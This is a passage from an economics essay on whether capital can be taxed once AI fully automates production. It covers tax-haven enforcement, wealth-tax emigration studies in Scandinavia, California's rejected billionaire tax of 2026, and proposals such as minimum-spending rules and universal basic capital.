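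|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 8.1 years | 2.7 years | 14 months |
| 20 percent | 2 years | 16 months | 10 months |
| 100 percent | 5 months | 4 months | 4 months |

In a slow economy, a government can raise its tax on capital and collect it from existing machines for years before the lost investment matters much. If returns were 100 percent, it would have only a few months.

Trammell and Patel also argue that robots could run factories in the emptiest or least educated parts of the world, whereas factories now need skilled workers nearby. They add that new technology might let owners put large amounts of capital at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. Energy and raw materials would still tie some factories to particular places.

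### Taxing owners where they live

These arguments apply to taxes on capital inside a country's borders. A government can instead tax its residents on everything they own worldwide, as Sweden did until 2007. Moving a factory abroad or into orbit then doesn't reduce its owner's tax. To avoid the tax, she has to hide her wealth or leave the country, and if people care as much about where they live as Trammell and Patel say, many will stay.

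Parrinello reports in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (2026) that more than 90 percent of the financial wealth people held offshore once escaped the tax authorities. The United States ended Swiss banking secrecy with a 2010 law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act. Under the law, any foreign bank that failed to report its American account holders would face a 30 percent tax on all the payments it received from the United States. A bank that earned $10 million a year from secret American accounts and received $1 billion a year in American payments would lose $300 million a year to the tax if it kept those accounts secret.

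The law inspired the Common Reporting Standard, under which more than 100 countries automatically tell each other about accounts held by foreigners. Parrinello cites research suggesting that this exchange closed up to 70 percent of the gap in Denmark's tax collection on offshore wealth. Danes left most of the money abroad but could no longer hide as much of it.

Other countries may gain less. The wealth that tax havens report is about 40 percent below estimates of what people hold there, partly because of shell companies. In Denmark and Britain, the authorities could identify the true owners of only 60 percent of the companies that merely hold investments. The standard also doesn't yet cover real estate or cryptocurrency.

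The largest gap is the United States, which doesn't take part. Although it forced Swiss banks to disclose account information, it receives more information than it provides, and American banks don't have to identify the people behind a company's account. It has become a good place to hide money from other governments. In *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, Godar and Vergara (2026) estimate that Latin Americans keep 44 percent of their offshore wealth there.

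### How many rich people leave

The evidence on emigration comes mostly from Scandinavia. In *Taxing Top Wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025) studied the abolition of Sweden's wealth tax and two earlier reforms in Denmark. They compared rich households affected by the reforms with unaffected ones, and found that raising the top rate by one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent.

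When a Swedish business owner left the country, employment in the owner's firms fell by a third on average, mostly because some firms closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45 percent of those that closed, and the effect on the national economy was very small. For each extra dollar of wealth tax, the government lost 22 cents to migration and more than twice as much, 54 cents, because people saved less or avoided the tax. If the two losses simply add up, it kept only about 24 cents.

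Wealthy households responded much more strongly in Norway. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol 2025) examines a 2022 reform that raised the top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent. Among households with more than 100 million kroner (about $10 million), the share leaving each year rose from 0.2 percent to over 2 percent. In Sweden, a one-percentage-point change in the wealth tax changed the yearly departure rate by only about 0.17 percentage points, so the Norwegian response was dozens of times larger relative to the size of the tax change.

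Norway raised its tax on dividends at the same time, which explains part of the difference. According to The Local (2025), about 300 very rich people had moved to Switzerland by 2024, and the economist Floris Zoutman blames the general tightening of taxes, not just the wealth tax. Switzerland is also unusually convenient, because a treaty frees Norwegians from Norwegian tax on the day they move there, while emigrants to other countries usually wait three years.

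Using a model, Blandhol projects that the Norwegian reform will eventually reduce wealth tax revenue by more than 80 percent, mostly because entrepreneurs leave, and national output by 1.3 percent. Dansk Industri, a Danish business group, scaled up the output figure to argue that a wealth tax would cost Denmark billions, as Frøseth notes in *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026). Applying the figure to Denmark is risky, since Blandhol stresses that the migration response depends on a country's institutions and that policy can change it. In her model, a tax of 1 percent on the market value of a firm when its owner emigrates reduces flight enough that the reform raises output overall.

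These studies are only a rough guide to an automated economy. Both find that firms do worse when their owners move away, but a factory run by AI wouldn't need its owner nearby. A country might therefore keep the factory and lose only the owner's taxes. But limiting inequality when returns are very high would take a much larger tax than any in these studies, which would give owners a stronger reason to leave.

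### California's billionaire tax

In January 2026, Mowshowitz called a proposed wealth tax on California's billionaires "grade-A stupid". He thinks technology investors are mostly bluffing when they threaten to leave over regulations or income taxes, but he thinks wealth taxes are different because the people affected "flee and take their capital with them". He also worried about founders whose wealth is in startup shares they can't easily sell. A founder with $2 billion in such shares and little cash would owe $100 million under a 5 percent tax.

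The proposal reached the November ballot as Proposition 40. People worth more than $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026 would have paid a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth. ITEP, a tax policy think tank, estimated that this would raise $100 billion. In *Proposition 40* (2026), the official analysis for voters, the Legislative Analyst's Office expected it to raise "tens of billions of dollars", with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax revenue.

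Since the tax depended on where people lived ten months before the vote, nobody could escape it by leaving during the campaign. But Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, reports that six of the state's 214 billionaires were widely thought to have left before that date, and that they would have paid $27 billion. Fewer than 3 percent of the taxpayers would therefore have paid more than a quarter of the revenue that ITEP had predicted.

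That is a warning for the future Trammell and Patel describe, in which wealth would be far more concentrated. If one person owned a tenth of all capital, the revenue from a tax would depend much more on what that person did than on the average rate of emigration among the rich.

Opponents argued that the tax would eventually lose money because the state would no longer collect income tax from those who left. David Gamage, a law professor who helped write the measure, replied that a one-time tax gives people no reason to keep leaving. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?*, he also points out that recent taxes on the rich in Massachusetts and Washington raised more than expected despite similar warnings. But those were taxes on income and capital gains, which Mowshowitz also expects most people to put up with.

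Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, reports that the union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028. That will be harder because voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Only another popular vote can undo the ban.

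Opponents of the tax spent less than half a cent for each dollar that its supporters hoped to raise. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million. This looks like the conversion of wealth into political power that Paul Graham fears, but Governor Gavin Newsom and several groups usually allied with his party, including Planned Parenthood, also opposed the measure. In the same election, voters in Washington and Colorado supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and Californians extended an existing tax on high incomes.

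Voters rejected the tax, so Mowshowitz's larger prediction, that it would end San Francisco's role as the capital of the technology industry, remains untested. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page began cutting ties with the state, while Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). A national tax would be harder to escape than a state tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

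### Why sanctions on tax havens could stop working

Piketty concluded that a high tax on capital would need strong international coordination, and Trammell and Patel think full automation makes that coordination both more necessary and more difficult. Tax havens are easy to punish today because their economies are small. A country's output depends mainly on its population and technology, so a haven can attract a lot of money on paper without becoming an economic power.

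Once machines can do all the work, capital alone could make a haven powerful. Suppose a haven starts with 1 percent of the world's capital, every investor sends all new investment there, and existing capital elsewhere doesn't wear out. The haven would have half of the world's capital after about 14 years if the return is 5 percent, but after 8 months if it is 100 percent. Trammell and Patel worry that such a country could soon make economic or even military threats against anyone who tried to sanction it.

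The American law against bank secrecy would then no longer deter banks. If the bank in the earlier example received only $20 million a year from the United States, its penalty would be $6 million, less than the $10 million it earns by protecting its clients.

A small island would probably run out of land and energy long before it held half the world's capital. A large country that kept its taxes low would be a more serious problem, and governments have already faced a mild version of it. Under a 2021 agreement, large multinational companies are supposed to pay a minimum tax wherever they operate. If a company pays too little in one country, others can collect the difference. But in January 2026, more than 145 countries agreed to exempt American companies from key parts of the system, as Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* describes.

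According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the exemption implements a political deal that the G7 countries made in June 2025, on the ground that American law already taxes these companies adequately. Other countries can qualify in principle, but the accounting network RSM notes that only the United States did at the start. So even if many countries agree on a common tax, they may have to exempt the country whose opposition would hurt them most.

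Against this, Trammell and Patel offer a "tenuous hope" that AI will make agreements easier to keep. AI systems might detect cheating sooner, and might let a government commit itself to punishing a cheat even when doing so hurts the government too. This matters because a haven has little to fear from a sanction that other governments would drop once it hurt them. Trammell and Patel think that making a global capital tax work will one day be the world's most pressing problem. They would also like redistribution between countries, since poor countries would no longer catch up by themselves, but consider it even more utopian.

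Mowshowitz is less worried about the technical difficulty. He says the great powers could enforce a wealth tax on Earth if they wanted one, by restricting the movement of money across borders and imposing their will on weaker countries. In his view, the real obstacles are that those in power may not want the tax or accept slower growth. He doubts that they would answer to voters once voters had lost their economic and military importance.

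He is probably right about weak havens, but he assumes that the great powers act together. If one of them wanted to be the haven, the others would face the problem Trammell and Patel describe. An agreement would be easier to reach before full automation, while every large country still needs the others' markets and workers.

### Helping small investors earn more

Trammell and Patel also suggest measures that would slow the growth of inequality without taking capital from anyone. One is to make it easier for small savers to pool their money, for example by letting some banks invest deposits more freely. They acknowledge that the government might in effect subsidize those banks by insuring their deposits more heavily.

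That subsidy could encourage bad investments. Suppose a bank puts $100 of deposits into startups that are equally likely to be worth $140 or $40 a year later. The investment loses $10 on average. But if the bank keeps the $40 gain and the government covers the $60 loss, the bank expects to make $20. Index funds let people pool their savings without this problem, because investors bear their own losses.

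Another measure is to get more companies to sell shares to the public. A government could relax the rules for public companies, tighten those for private ones, or tax public companies at a lower rate. If private companies paid 25 percent tax on their profits and public ones paid 20 percent, a company with $1 billion in annual profit would save $50 million a year by listing. In an extreme version that Trammell and Patel attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, governments would merge the leading AI projects into one or a few publicly traded companies and regulate them like utilities.

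Relaxing disclosure rules would leave small investors knowing even less about what a company's technology is worth. But if AI makes the paperwork easier, as Trammell expects, going public could become cheaper without weaker rules.

The stock market listings of 2026 make it seem less urgent to force companies to list. To give ordinary investors much more than those listings did, a rule would have to make companies list early, while most of their growth was still to come. Such a rule would also expose those investors to many companies that never grew. None of these measures would stop people who save more from growing richer relative to those who save less.

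### Making the rich spend

Trammell and Patel suggest limiting saving directly with a minimum spending rule for individuals, similar to the one that already requires American foundations to spend part of their assets each year. If most people reinvest half their income and nobody may reinvest more than that, all fortunes that earn the same return grow at the same pace. The government could also apply the rule over a lifetime by capping what people may leave to their heirs.

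Trammell and Patel admit that if the government confiscates whatever people fail to spend, this policy is a "somewhat ham-fisted" 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level. They see some value in its simplicity and in politicians not having to call it a tax.

Mowshowitz objects that requiring people to spend part of their income would cause enormous waste. At a 15 percent return, Anna's $1 trillion of robot factories would earn her $150 billion a year. If she had to spend half of that but wanted only $1 million a year for herself, she might build palaces that nobody lives in. A tax of the same size, $75 billion a year, would at least give the money to people who could use it.

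Much depends on what counts as spending, as Mowshowitz also points out. If gifts to strangers count, Anna could give away the $75 billion without wasting any of it. If gifts to her children or her own foundation also count, her family could keep control of the money. Trammell and Patel note that some people would choose spending close to investment, such as research. A rule loose enough to avoid waste would therefore be easy to evade, and a government that could enforce the definition of spending could probably collect an ordinary tax.

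Trammell and Patel also mention the opposite rule, a maximum on spending, to stop poorer people from using up capital that they and their heirs will always need. Someone with $100,000 who earns a 20 percent annual return and spends $30,000 a year would have almost nothing left after six years. Once people can no longer rebuild their savings from wages, that loss could be permanent. But a spending limit would restrict the poorest people most, and a guaranteed income could protect them without one.

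### Giving everyone shares

Universal basic capital would spread ownership more directly. In the June interview with Patel, Imas warned that it would do little for someone who loses a job within six months. A gift of $10,000 in shares produces only $500 a year at a 5 percent return. Imas suggested combining several policies, because a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, sets a minimum income as soon as it becomes law. He compared distributing shares to old proposals to privatize Social Security, the American state pension, by giving everyone a basket of stocks.

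Trammell thought his own proposal, to buy the shares with tax revenue, would not differ much from redistributing the shares themselves. The main difference is that a broad tax spreads the cost beyond the companies' owners.

The amount needed depends on how quickly the largest fortunes outgrow the rest. Suppose the richest savers' fortunes would otherwise grow four percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Each year, the government taxes these savers, uses the money to buy shares worth a fixed percentage of their fortunes, and gives the shares to everyone else. If people keep what they receive and the tax doesn't change how anyone saves, then in the long run

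savers' share of all wealth = 1 − (yearly transfer ÷ growth gap)

A transfer of 1 percent a year leaves the savers with 75 percent of all wealth, and a transfer of 2 percent leaves them with half. If very high returns widen the gap to 20 percentage points, a transfer of 1 percent leaves them with 95 percent, and only a transfer of 10 percent leaves them with half. A single country that took a tenth of its largest fortunes every year would give their owners a strong reason to leave, so a share program on that scale would probably need an international agreement too.
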